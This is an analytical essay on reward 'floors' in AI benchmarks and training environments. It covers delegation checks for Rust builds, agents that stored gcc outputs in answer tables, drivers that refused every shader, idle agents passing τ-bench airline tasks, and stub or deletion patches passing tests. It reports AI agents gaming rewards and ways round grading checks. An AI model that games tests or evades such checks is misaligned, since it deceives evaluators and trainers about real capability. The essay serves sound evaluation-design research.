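Zarov and colleagues concluded that whether a program was written "from scratch in a given language" depends on its source and build, and can't be established from its behaviour. They therefore check this before the program runs. The checks give the following guarantees for the Rust environments, where "unsafe" code means sections exempt from some of the compiler's safety rules, and the toolchain is the compiler and its supporting tools.

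| Check | What it is meant to guarantee |
|---|---|
| No unsafe code | The program cannot bypass the other checks by making low-level calls directly |
| No functions that start processes | The program cannot launch another program, and neither can the output of a submitted compiler |
| Approved linking | All compiled code comes from the fresh build, the toolchain or a fixed list of system libraries |
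| Approved packages | No dependency brings in outside compiled code or runs code during the build |
| Controlled build | The build runs offline, from clean directories, with a toolchain that matches a recorded fingerprint |
| Clean image | The sandbox contains no Python interpreter or similar program to hand the work to |

These checks work together. For example, the ban on starting processes relies on the ban on unsafe code, because unsafe code could start a process without the process check detecting it.

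Zarov and colleagues decided against relying on run-time isolation, or jails. A jail limits what a program can do while it runs, but the program can still contain an interpreter or a table of finished answers. They keep jails only as an additional layer.

A submission can also have another program do the work in advance and store the answers in a table. In the C compiler environment, the test programs for training were public, and gcc was available because the build needed it. One agent ran gcc on the public programs and stored the results in its submission. The environment tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations were superficial, and the table matched all 518 copies. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission. More substantial alterations raised the table's failure rate to 98.6%, but Zarov and colleagues regard generating new programs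 for each build as the complete fix.

A benchmark can block both tables and wrappers by using fresh or hidden inputs and removing the other program at grading. With only the first defence, a wrapper can still call the other program for a new answer each time. With only the second, a table still works because its answers are already stored.

Build checks would be difficult to add to ProgramBench because it lets agents choose any language, and each language needs its own version of the checks. For OCaml, Zarov and colleagues had to write a strict reader for build files because those files can run code. In ProgramBench's original evaluation, 36% of the 1,800 submissions were mainly in Python and 6% were shell scripts. A shell script normally works by calling other programs, so a ban on starting processes would effectively ban the language. ProgramGym asks for a compiled language, which would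 make these checks more practical.

### Honest builds that the checks block

A strict check that rejects unsafe code or code that runs during the build can also fail an agent whose program does all its own work. Rust programmers use unsafe code for speed or to access hardware, and many ordinary packages run code during the build.

Zarov and colleagues report that their hardening blocked honest builds, but they don't count these cases separately. They fixed problems in 23 repositories where either builds were blocked or results were hidden by the grader or a limit on output length. A delegation check could have rejected honest work in well under 23 repositories.

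False rejections do particular harm in training. If an environment gives a working program a score of zero, the training algorithm makes similar attempts less likely, as it would after a real failure. Suppose half of the legitimate programs use a technique that the check wrongly forbids. The model will learn to avoid that technique, even if it produces better software. Random errors would tend to average out over many attempts, but these errors repeatedly penalise the same behaviour.

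Zarov and colleagues respond by measuring false positives in actual training attempts and by letting blocks be re-evaluated, so a rejection is not permanent. They also treat warnings from run-time checks as information, not as grounds for rejection. When a jail fails to start, the grader records the failure beside the result and still returns a grade. If it refused to grade, agents could abort a session by disabling the jail.

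## Where else do empty or constant answers earn reward?

Zarov and colleagues also found agents that earned much of the reward by giving the same useless answer to every test, unlike submissions that hand their work to another program, which at least give right answers. Several well-known benchmarks also reward such useless answers, though the causes and the scores they earn vary.

### When most tests have the same correct result

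One environment in the Avalon-M1 training run asks agents to write a driver for OpenGL ES 2.0, a graphics interface common on phones. Applications supply shaders, small programs that determine where shapes appear and the colour of each pixel, and the driver has to compile them. Some tests check that the driver refuses to compile a faulty shader. A driver that refused every shader would have given the correct result in 93% of the shader-compilation cases that agents could see.

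The three highest-scoring drivers rejected every shader, so an application couldn't draw even one triangle with them. They scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of that (roughly 0.57 to 0.61) came from the rejections. The best genuine attempt at a working driver scored 0.37.

A little algebra shows why honest work fared so badly. Let q be the share of cases where refusal is correct, so that refusing everything passes q of them. A real compiler that accepts a share a of the valid shaders and refuses a share b of the faulty ones passes a(1 − q) + bq. It beats blanket refusal only if

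a(1 − q) > (1 − b)q

With q = 0.93, even a compiler that accepts every valid shader must reject more than 92% of the faulty ones. Shaders can break the language's rules in many ways, and an unfinished compiler is likely to accept many faulty ones. This probably explains the score of 0.37, although Zarov and colleagues do not break it down.

The same fault appeared in an environment where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program scored 28.74, 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly 28.74, though some of those may have ended with unfinished interpreters that could not yet run anything.

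Tests of refusal, like help tests, are worth having, but the problem is again that every test gets equal weight. Designers can change the scoring formula so that a constant answer earns nothing, but in a cryptography environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, such a formula still rewarded answers chosen by coin flip.

### When the correct action is to do nothing

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, test agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. When the conversation ends, the reward is

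r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

When a request is impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the expected final database is the same as the starting one. If the task also requires no particular text, r_output is 1 whatever the agent writes. An agent that stops immediately, without looking anything up or answering the customer, gets the full reward.

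This is how the do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). Zhu and colleagues found that it passes only 6% of the shop tasks. They also tried an agent that sends the customer everything in the database, which passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It passes the same tasks as the do-nothing agent, plus a few where the required text is easy to include by accident (in one case just "4"). Requiring some text in every refusal would therefore fix this only if an agent could not produce that text by sending everything it has.

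Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a successful conversation but not sufficient. They accept this because comparing databases is fast and avoids subjective human judgements. Their example of the problem is an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which is a much smaller failure than not replying at all.

#### Did the idle agent really beat GPT-4o?

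Zhu and colleagues report that the idle agent outperforms one that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The main results in the τ-bench paper support this. GPT-4o had the highest airline score of the 12 models tested, 35.2%, which is below the idle agent's 38%.

But the gap of 2.8 points is less than two tasks out of 50, and GPT-4o's score varied by more than that within the same paper. It was 33.2% in another experiment and ranged from 30.0% to 40.6% across four ways of simulating the customer. A copy of the project's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *τ-bench*, lists 42.0%. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4o did about as well on the airline tasks as an agent that did nothing. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o did far better, scoring 61.2% against the idle agent's 6%.

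The idle agent compares even better on pass^k, a reliability measure introduced by Yao and colleagues. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The idle agent gets the same result every time, so it scores 38% for any k. In the Ecosyste.ms copy, GPT-4o drops from 42.0% for one attempt to 27.3% for two, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from 46.0% to 32.6%, so both score below the idle agent when k is 2.

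A capable agent can also lose points by trying to help. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, far below the score for doing nothing. An agent that doesn't know the refund rules has no reason to refuse a refund, so it may issue one, change the database and fail a task it would have passed by doing nothing. Missed refusals may not explain the whole drop, because the rules also cover matters such as baggage allowances.

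#### Later scores and the cleaned task set

Later agents scored clearly higher than the idle agent. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists a top score of 56% among agents using models from 2025. That is 28 tasks, compared with the idle agent's 19.

The same site has since patched the task set. Its entry for the 50 original airline tasks, *Benchmark*, warns that 24 have known faults, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory rules and ambiguous descriptions, and directs readers to a cleaned version with the other 26.

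This patch addresses a different problem and may leave the floor in place, because a request can be clearly impossible, have a correct answer key, and still reward an agent for doing nothing. The idle agent's score on the cleaned set is unknown without a run, since it depends on how many of the 19 tasks it passed remain. It would score 0% if none remain and 73%, nearly twice the original floor, if all do.

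#### Where else inaction pays

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A" because the information does not exist. According to Zhu and colleagues, the language model that marks these tasks accepts an empty reply as correct. They report that an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of tasks.

Zarov and colleagues found related faults in games and similar environments, where passive or losing play could earn as much reward as active or winning play. They fixed 11 environment repositories in this category, but the category also includes rewards that grew with the number of tool calls an agent made, so fewer than 11 may have rewarded passive play.

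An agent that does nothing earns no reward when the starting state can't be the right answer. In BIRD, an agent must write a database query that answers a question, and the benchmark compares the query's results with those of a correct query. Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on BIRD as part of a worked example of good reporting, and it scored 0%.

### When the input already resembles the answer

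In retrosynthesis, a chemist starts with a target molecule (the product) and works out which simpler molecules (the reactants) would combine to form it. One of the Avalon-M1 environments sets this problem. Its grader gave partial credit by comparing the molecular fingerprint of the proposed reactants with that of the true ones. A molecular fingerprint is a list of bits, each of which records whether the molecule has a certain small structural feature.

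A chemical reaction usually changes only a few bonds, so most of the product's features were already present in the reactants. An agent could therefore score 0.67 by submitting the product as its own reactant, which is not a valid answer chemically.

A common measure of similarity divides the number of bits that two fingerprints share by the number that appear in either one. In an invented example where the product has 50 bits, the reactants have 55 and they share 42, the similarity is 42 / (50 + 55 − 42) = 0.67.

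Zarov and colleagues compare the 0.67 with honest wrong answers, which averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. They do not give a best honest score, so the size of this floor relative to good work is unknown. The comparison does show how accurate an agent must be before trying is worthwhile. Assume that a fully correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns w on average. An agent that is right with probability p expects

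p + (1 − p)w

This exceeds 0.67 only when p is above about 20% for w = 0.59, or about 48% for w = 0.37. Below those thresholds, copying the question scores higher.

Other tasks could have the same fault if the right output is a small edit of the input. If a grader scored a repaired file by its textual similarity to the correct file, an agent could get nearly full marks by returning the broken file unchanged. Exact matching would remove this reward for doing nothing, but it would also remove the partial credit that the designers wanted.

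### When the scale starts below the simplest predictor

Some environments ask agents to build a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house. The simplest predictor ignores the house and always answers with the average price in the training data. Its error is large, but the reward depends on how the designer converts errors into scores. One usual conversion is

score = (E_0 − E) / (E_0 − E_best)

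Here E is the submission's error, E_best is an error low enough to earn 1, and E_0 is an error high enough to earn 0.

Suppose E_best is 20,000 dollars and always answering with the average price gives an error of 50,000. If the designer sets E_0 at 100,000, perhaps because a broken submission had that error in a trial run, the average-price predictor scores (100,000 − 50,000) / 80,000, or about 0.63. A model with an error of 35,000 has closed half the gap between the simplest predictor and the best one, but it scores only 0.81. If E_0 is 50,000 instead, the average-price predictor scores 0 and the model scores 0.5.

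Zarov and colleagues found this fault in their machine-learning environments, where the zero point lay below the trivial baseline and a predictor of the mean could "score highly". They give no figure. The fault is easy to overlook until someone submits the mean, because the grader works as designed and better models do get higher scores.

### When tests of a single function accept a stub

The floors described so far all come from agent tasks with unusual graders, but ordinary programming problems, where a model writes one function and tests check it, can have them too.

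Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained small language models to judge whether code is correct. They labelled their training examples using test results, so they first checked the tests, because any test that passed useless code would have led them to label that code correct. One of their sources was the Java part of CoderEval, which has 230 problems from open-source projects.

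Crupi and colleagues first ran each problem's reference solution and found 20 problems where it failed the tests. Next they submitted functions with an empty body, which passed the tests for 9 problems. They then tried functions that contained only a default return value, such as `return null;` for an object or `return 0;` for a whole number, and these passed the tests for 17 more. Three further problems gave inconsistent results on repeated runs. Removing all of these left 181 problems.

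Both kinds of stub follow one trivial rule, which is to return the default value if the function needs one and do nothing otherwise. The 9 problems presumably involve functions that return nothing, since a Java function that must return a value does not compile with an empty body. A program that applied this rule would solve 26 of the 230 problems, so the floor is 11.3%. The ceiling is too low, since the reference solutions fail on 20 problems and can score at most 91.3%. The original developers' code therefore scores about 80 points higher than the stubs.

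A stub might legitimately pass a test suite. Suppose a function looks up a user by name, and its only test uses a name that is not in the system. The correct result is `null`, which is what the stub returns. If a function returns nothing, a test may check only that the call does not crash.

Crupi and colleagues ran the same checks on 544 Java problems from MultiPL-E, which translates two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, into other languages. They did not have to remove any because of stubs, probably because those problems ask for small self-contained functions and the tests compare outputs for several inputs. CoderEval's functions often depend on other code in a real project, and their effects are harder to check. Trivial answers may therefore score higher on more realistic tasks, although two collections are too few to establish a pattern.

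#### Deleting a statement in Defects4J

Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, report a similar-looking result for Defects4J, a collection of 835 real faults from 17 Java projects that researchers use to compare automatic program repair tools. They excluded 180 faults that they could not compile or test consistently in their set-up. For each of the other 655, they deleted one statement at a time from the faulty program and ran the tests after each deletion.

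For 69 faults, deleting some code made every test pass. The human repair for 10 of these also only deleted code, so a deletion could be right. For the other 59 faults, or 9.0%, the passing patch was very likely wrong.

One example comes from a library that formats help messages for command-line programs. The code was supposed to print the name of an option's argument unless the name was empty, but it checked only whether a name existed. The developers fixed this by making the check stricter. A patch that instead deleted the line that prints the name also passed the tests, even though it stopped the name from ever appearing.

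This is weaker evidence of a floor than the CoderEval result. Crupi and colleagues chose a fixed answer, an empty function, before running the tests. Krafczyk and Schmid's procedure tried up to 300 deletions per fault and used the tests to pick one that worked, so the 9.0% is the share of faults for which at least one wrong deletion passes. An agent facing hidden tests would have to choose which statement to delete without that help, and would probably succeed much less often. The procedure also used the failing tests to identify suspicious statements and tried deleting only those, so it had some information about where the fault was.

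The result is a warning for repair tools, however, because many of them generate large numbers of patches and keep one that passes the tests. Any of these tools could use repeated deletion, which under that rule "repairs" 10.5% of the workable faults, counting the 10 where deletion may be right. Krafczyk and Schmid also reanalysed published results for one tool, jGenProg, on an older version of the collection. It had fixed 31 of 259 workable faults (12.0%), but 19 of 239 (7.9%) when they excluded faults that a deletion could trivially fix.

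### How large and how common these floors are

The scores below use different scales, so a floor means most in comparison with the best honest score in the same row.

| Task | Trivial policy | Floor | Best honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics driver (Avalon-M1) | Refuse every shader | About 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.37 |
| WebAssembly interpreter (Avalon-M1) | Print "error" for every program | 28.74 | About 38.3 |
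| τ-bench, airline | Do nothing | 38% | 35.2% in the original paper, 56% on a later leaderboard |
| τ-bench, airline | Send the whole database | 40% | As above |
| τ-bench, shop | Do nothing | 6% | 61.2% in the original paper |
| τ-bench, shop | Send the whole database | 9.6% | As above |
| WebArena | Do nothing | 4.4% | No comparable figure |
| BIRD | Do nothing | 0% | 74.9% |
| Retrosynthesis (Avalon-M1) | Return the product | 0.67 | Not reported (honest wrong answers averaged 0.37 to 0.59) |
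| Predicting a number (Avalon-M1) | Always answer with the mean | "High", with no figure | Not reported |
| CoderEval, Java | Return nothing or a default value | 11.3% | No comparable figure, because Crupi and colleagues removed these problems first |

The graphics driver's floor is estimated from the 80% share, assuming a driver with no other working parts would earn the same credit for refusing. Even if the estimate is somewhat off, the floor is well above the best honest score. The WebAssembly floor is three quarters of the best honest score, and the idle airline agent reaches about two thirds of the later 56% score. On the shop tasks, the idle agent gets only a tenth of GPT-4o's score. The airline and shop tasks use the same reward formula, so the difference comes from the mix of tasks, and a designer can't judge the floor from the formula alone.

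These cases are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to report a floor when it is large. Zarov and colleagues come closest to a count. In 16 environment repositories, they fixed floors where a constant answer or an echo of the input earned much of the score. That is about one in nine if each of the run's 147 environments has its own repository. They fixed delegation about as often (15 repositories) and leaks of the reference answer much more often (60).

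More than 16 environments probably have floors, because the audits examined only what agents had done in training and would have missed any floor that no agent had found. There is no similar count for published benchmarks.

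## Does a floor change which model looks better?

Zhu points out in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the checklist, that the idle airline agent's 38% also beats the 35% scored by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. But people mostly use leaderboards to compare real models, and how a floor affects that comparison depends on whether all the models get the points that trivial behaviour earns.

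### When every model collects the whole floor

Suppose a trivial policy passes a share f of the tests, and every model passes those tests too. If a model also passes a share s of the remaining tests, its pass rate is

S = f + (1 − f)s

For two models A and B, the difference is

S_A − S_B = (1 − f)(s_A − s_B)

The factor 1 − f is positive, so the better model still ranks higher, but by less. With f = 0.3, models with s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 score 0.37 and 0.44, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7. The ratio shrinks more, since the second model passes twice as many of the tests that take skill but scores only 19% higher.

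Failure rates are a better basis for ratios. The share of tests a model fails is 1 − S = (1 − f)(1 − s), so the factor 1 − f cancels when we divide one model's failure rate by another's. The second model fails 11% fewer tests than the first with or without the floor.

The floor adds f(1 − s) to a model's score, so it helps weak models most. With f = 0.3, it adds 27 points to a model with s = 0.1 and only 3 points to one with s = 0.9.

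A smaller gap between models can be just as easy to detect. If every model always passes the trivial tests, those tests add no random variation, so the noise in the scores shrinks by the same factor as the gap. The smaller gap is a problem for readers who care about its size, such as those deciding whether a better model is worth a higher price.

### When the order reverses

Models do not always collect the whole floor. Let c be the share of the trivial tests that a model passes. Its score is then

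S = fc + (1 − f)s

In the invented case below, f is again 0.3. Model A copies the reference program's help and error messages exactly and implements little else. Model B mainly implements the program's functions, and its help pages have a different layout from the reference program's.

| Model | Trivial tests passed | Other tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 0.37 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.29 |

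B has twice as much working function and ranks lower. In general, A leads if

f(c_A − c_B) > (1 − f)(s_B − s_A)

Here B's advantage on the other tests adds 0.07 to its score, so B falls behind if it fails more than about 23% of the trivial tests. If the floor were below about 0.09, B would stay ahead even if it failed all of them. Like B, the honest graphics drivers in Avalon-M1 did better on the other tests, but they failed enough trivial ones to score below drivers that refused every shader.

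The order can also reverse when both models receive the full floor score, if the floor is larger on some tasks than on others. A floor of f_t shrinks the score gap between models on that task to 1 − f_t times what it would be without the floor, so the task has less influence on which model has the higher average. Suppose a benchmark has one task with a floor of 60% and one with no floor. Model C passes 80% of the non-trivial tests on the first task and 20% on the second, an average of 50%. Model D passes 30% and 60%, an average of 45%. With the floor included, D ranks higher, because C scores 92% and 20%, an average of 56%, while D scores 72% and 60%, an average of 66%.

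This second kind of reversal can happen only when models are good at different tasks. It may be uncommon in ProgramBench, where Yang and colleagues found that largely the same tasks are hard for different models.

### Stricter tests left ProgramBench's order unchanged

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 on the same tasks with two sets of generated tests. For the stricter set, the test-writing agent had revised weak tests identified by an automatic checker and a dummy program. The four models' pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter set, but their ranking was the same.

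This is reassuring, but four models are a small sample. The result would also be unsurprising if their scores were far apart, and Yang and colleagues do not report the gaps.

The fall in the floor can also explain only part of the lower scores. The average share of tests that the dummy program passed was 18.5% without the extra checks and 3.7% with them. If s stays the same, the formula for a shared floor predicts a drop of

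(0.185 − 0.037)(1 − s)

That is at most 14.8 points, for a model that passes nothing else, and 7.4 points for a model with s = 0.5. Unless some other trivial program had a much higher floor on the weaker tests, the rest of the drop came from stricter checks of real behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rankings stay the same under stricter tests than that they stay the same when a floor is removed. It also doesn't show how the models would rank without help-text passes, because a copied help message can pass a strict test.

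### Stronger tests changed SWE-bench's ranks

On SWE-bench, correcting the marking did change the rankings. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for the benchmark's tasks. It found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient and 345 wrong patches that the original marking had passed. The corrections affected 40.9% of entries on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and changed 18 ranks. On the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand, they affected 24.4% of entries and changed 11 ranks.

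Zhu and colleagues restate the Verified result by saying that 24% of the top 50 positions are incorrect. "Top 50" is approximate, since 11 changes at 24.4% imply about 45 entries. The figures also do not show how far the entries moved, and two neighbours that swap places count as two changes.

A small number of faulty tasks was enough to change the rankings. Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 5%. One task is worth 0.2 points on that leaderboard, so two closely matched entries can swap places if one had a few more wrong patches than the other. They also found errors in how the original grading code read test results, so the new tests may not explain every correction.

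This evidence concerns weak tests more than trivial passes, because a wrong patch that passes usually contains some real work, as the seaborn patch did. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five "solved" SWE-bench patches is wrong, and the errors it describes are the kind made in attempted repairs. It classifies 46% of them as faulty logic, 29% as incomplete fixes, 13% as confusion between data types, and 12% as mishandled boundary cases such as empty input.

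SWE-bench gives no partial credit, and an empty patch does not fix the fault. Its rankings still changed when undeserved credit was removed, because some entries had received more of it than others. A benchmark can therefore have a floor near zero and still rank models wrongly. Using harder tasks does not prevent this either. *SWE-ABS* strengthened tests at a similar rate (64.7%) on SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scores 33 points lower than on Verified.

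The two results are compatible. Four models' scores may differ enough that the models stay in the same order when the tests change a lot, while a small change can reorder a leaderboard of about 45 entries with similar scores.

### What strict metrics gain and lose

Trivial credit can't raise ProgramBench's all-or-nothing measure, the share of tasks resolved, unless a trivial program passes a whole suite. A second measure, "almost resolved", counts tasks on which the program passes at least 95% of the tests. A floor helps a little here. A model that collects all of it reaches the threshold if

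s ≥ 1 − 0.05/(1 − f)

| Floor | Share of the other tests needed to reach 95% overall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 94.4% |
| 0.3 | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 75% |

Even if half of the tests are trivial, a model must pass 90% of the rest. The measure is easy to satisfy only when nearly all the tests are trivial.

Trivial tests can still affect the ranking under strict metrics, because a good program can lose credit by failing them. If model B improved until every function worked but kept its own help layout, it would still get no credit for resolving the task. It would also miss the 95% threshold if the help tests it failed made up more than 5% of the suite.

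An all-or-nothing measure also magnifies the effect of other faults in the tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that an agent may have no reasonable way to discover some tested behaviour, and names the sequence-analysis tool seqtk as a likely case. One such test could make a task impossible to resolve while barely changing its pass rate. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and report finding no test that used a flag or subcommand missing from the program's documentation.

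The main drawback of strict metrics is that they can't separate weak models. When ProgramBench launched in May 2026, no model resolved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the 95% threshold on 3.0% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% (one task fewer) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT 5 mini, all scored 0.0%.

Pass rates did separate the models, but Yang and colleagues limit them to relative comparisons because pass rates are a poor guide to how much of a program works. A floor is another reason for this limit, since it inflates the scores and distorts their ratios. Even the ranking is reliable only if the models gain about the same amount from the floor and its size does not vary too much between tasks.

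### What the newer results show

By 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, the scores were no longer all zero. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT 5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning settings, writing in C at one and Python at the other.

Vals AI (2026) published results for 64 model entries in *ProgramBench* on 12 October 2026. The company runs the 200 tasks itself, with the same agent software and the same limits of 1,000 steps and six hours, so its table is separate from the benchmark team's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 is first, with 18.5% of tasks resolved, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (7.0%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (6.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (5.5%).

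The all-or-nothing measure now separates the leaders, but it still barely distinguishes most of the other entries. Of the 64 entries, 33 resolved no task and another 14 resolved exactly one. GPT 5.4 resolved one task at its "high" reasoning setting and none at the more intensive "xhigh" setting, so much of the order among low-scoring entries is probably due to luck.

The five models with the highest pass rates have a different order on the strict measures:

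| Model | Tasks resolved | Tasks at 95% or more | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 107 | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the lowest pass rate of the five models but the second-highest count on both strict measures. If the floor were the same size on every task and every model received all of it, the order of pass rates would not change, so such a floor could not cause this difference in ranking.

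GPT-6 Astra's higher overall pass rate comes entirely from tasks that it did not nearly complete. Fable's 107 nearly complete tasks must average between 95% and 100%, so its other 93 must average between 63% and 69% to give its overall pass rate of 82.7%. By the same reasoning, the 100 tasks that Astra did not nearly complete average between 71% and 76%.

Astra may have built more of those programs, and trivial credit could also contribute. More of Fable's programs may also have failed to build. Six extra zeros could lower Fable's average by up to three points, more than the 2.7-point gap between the two models. We can't use the averages to distinguish between these explanations.

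For someone who wants a finished replacement for a program, the strict measures are the better guide to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI reports that each model passes at least half of the tests on 166 tasks, so they look equal at that threshold. At the 95% threshold, Fable 5 has 66 tasks and Opus 4.8 has 31. A floor also affects results much more at the 50% threshold. If trivial behaviour passes 30% of the tests (f = 0.3), a model could reach 50% by passing 29% of the others.

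The *ProgramBench* page of Stanford University's AIMS Lab gives fractional scores on individual tasks for 12 models. If researchers measured each task's floor with a program that prints stored text, they could use those scores to test whether uneven floors affect these rankings. They would need the result of every test to find out whether one model loses trivial credit that another collects.

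## What does a floor do to a model trained on the reward?

Reinforcement learning compares attempts by a single model, much as a leaderboard compares finished models, but the result changes what the model tries next. The effect of a floor still depends on which attempts receive it, but an early advantage for trivial behaviour can grow during training because behaviour that scores well becomes more common in later attempts.

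### When every attempt collects the floor

GRPO, as explained earlier, gives each attempt, or rollout, the advantage (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover its group. Suppose every rollout passes the trivial tests. As with a shared floor on a leaderboard, rollout i's reward is then f + (1 − f)s_i, where f is the share of trivial tests and s_i is the share of the other tests that it passes. Subtracting the mean removes f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − f, which leaves

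A_i = (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The floor has cancelled out, so the model gets the same training signal as it would without the trivial tests. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for competitive programming on synthetic problems, makes a similar point about tests whose expected answers are wrong. All eight rollouts for a problem are scored on the same tests, so an error that shifts every reward equally tends to cancel out, but an error that affects some solutions more than others does not.

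Some algorithms skip the division by the standard deviation. RLOO, for example, uses the difference between a rollout's reward and the average reward of the other rollouts. With these algorithms, a shared floor of 0.3 shrinks every advantage on the task by 30%, so the task has less influence on the model than one without a floor.

If every rollout in a group earns only the floor reward, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group, just as if every rollout had scored zero. Zarov and colleagues drop such groups from training.

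Dividing by the standard deviation also means that when only one rollout's reward differs from the rest, the size of the gap doesn't affect its advantage. In a group of eight, a rollout that scores higher than seven tied ones gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether it scored 0.01 more or 1 more. If seven rollouts get no reward and the eighth gets a small one for a trivial answer, the update reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a single correct program.

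### When a constant answer beats early honest work

Suppose four rollouts give a constant answer that scores 0.3, and four make an honest early attempt that scores 0.1. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the constant answers get an advantage of +1, the honest attempts get −1, and the update makes honest attempts less likely.

Small improvements don't solve this. If one honest attempt doubles its score to 0.2, the group's mean becomes 0.2125 and that attempt's advantage is still negative, at about −0.13. If all eight rollouts had been honest, the same improvement would have produced an advantage of +2.65.

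As training goes on, the constant answer becomes more common in each group. When seven of eight rollouts give it and the honest one scores lower, the honest one gets an advantage of −2.65. When all eight give it, learning stops. An honest attempt that scores above 0.3 would get +2.65 and could lead the model away from the constant answer, but such attempts are rare. If 1% of rollouts are still honest and 2% of those beat the constant answer, only about one in 310 groups of 16 contains such an attempt.

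Subtracting 0.3 from every reward has no effect, because the advantage depends only on differences within the group. If the designer also replaces negative results with zero, all eight rollouts in the original example get zero. The honest attempts are no longer penalised, but the model learns nothing from the group. To reward the honest attempts, the designer has to change which tests earn credit. If the constant answers pass 30 trivial tests out of 100 and the honest attempts pass 10 of the other 70, removing the trivial tests gives the constant answers 0 and the honest attempts 0.14, which reverses the advantages.

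Doing nothing can also trap a model in environments where a rollout can lose reward as well as gain it. In a trading environment, a model that makes no trades gets a reward of zero, which is better than the negative reward it would get for losing money. To discourage inaction in several such environments, Zarov and colleagues leave zero-reward rollouts out of the update. This works because inaction has a recognisable score, but it would not exclude a constant answer that earns 0.3, which would need a different check.

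#### When honest attempts are risky

Training can also lead a model to settle at the floor even though it sometimes scores higher. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models to optimise code for speed. Under GRPO and RLOO, the models ended up copying the input program. Copying is safe, presumably because the copy still works and is no slower, whereas a rewrite may break the program.

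An alternative, TailRL, gives more weight to rare high rewards. At every reward level, it splits one unit of credit equally among the rollouts that score above that level. A rollout's weight is the credit it accumulates from zero up to its own reward, and its advantage is that weight minus the group's average.

In the invented group below, a copy earns 0.3, a successful rewrite earns 0.5 and a broken rewrite earns 0. The two methods use different scales, so only the signs are comparable.

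| Rollouts | Reward | GRPO advantage | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0.3 | +0.50 each | −0.0025 each |
| One successful rewrite | 0.5 | +1.63 | +0.1975 |
| Three broken rewrites | 0 | −1.21 each | −0.0625 each |
| All four rewrites, summed | | −1.98 | +0.01 |

The last row shows whether the update moves the model towards copying or rewriting. GRPO reinforces the successful rewrite, but the three failures outweigh it, so the model moves towards copying. TailRL moves the model very slightly towards rewriting.

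Ramasubramanian and colleagues report a 7.7-fold speedup with TailRL when they took the best of 1,024 samples. That measure suits a method designed to produce rare successes, but it doesn't show how good a typical sample was. The comparison varied the training method but not the task. It therefore shows that models can settle on a trivial answer, but not how much they would have learned if copying had earned no reward.

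TailRL would still penalise the honest attempts worth 0.1 in the first example, giving them an advantage of −0.025 and the constant answers +0.025. Any method that gives a higher advantage to a higher reward will favour the constant answer until some honest attempt scores higher.

### When the method divides by the mean

A floor that cancels out under GRPO can still do harm under other methods. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward:

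A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (mean of r)

MaxRL is for rewards of 0 or 1, where the mean reward is the share of rollouts that succeeded. It divides by this mean, which gives more weight to hard tasks, where few rollouts succeed. The paper reports that MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO in every setting tested, so designers have a reason to adopt it. Some may want to use the same formula with partial credit.

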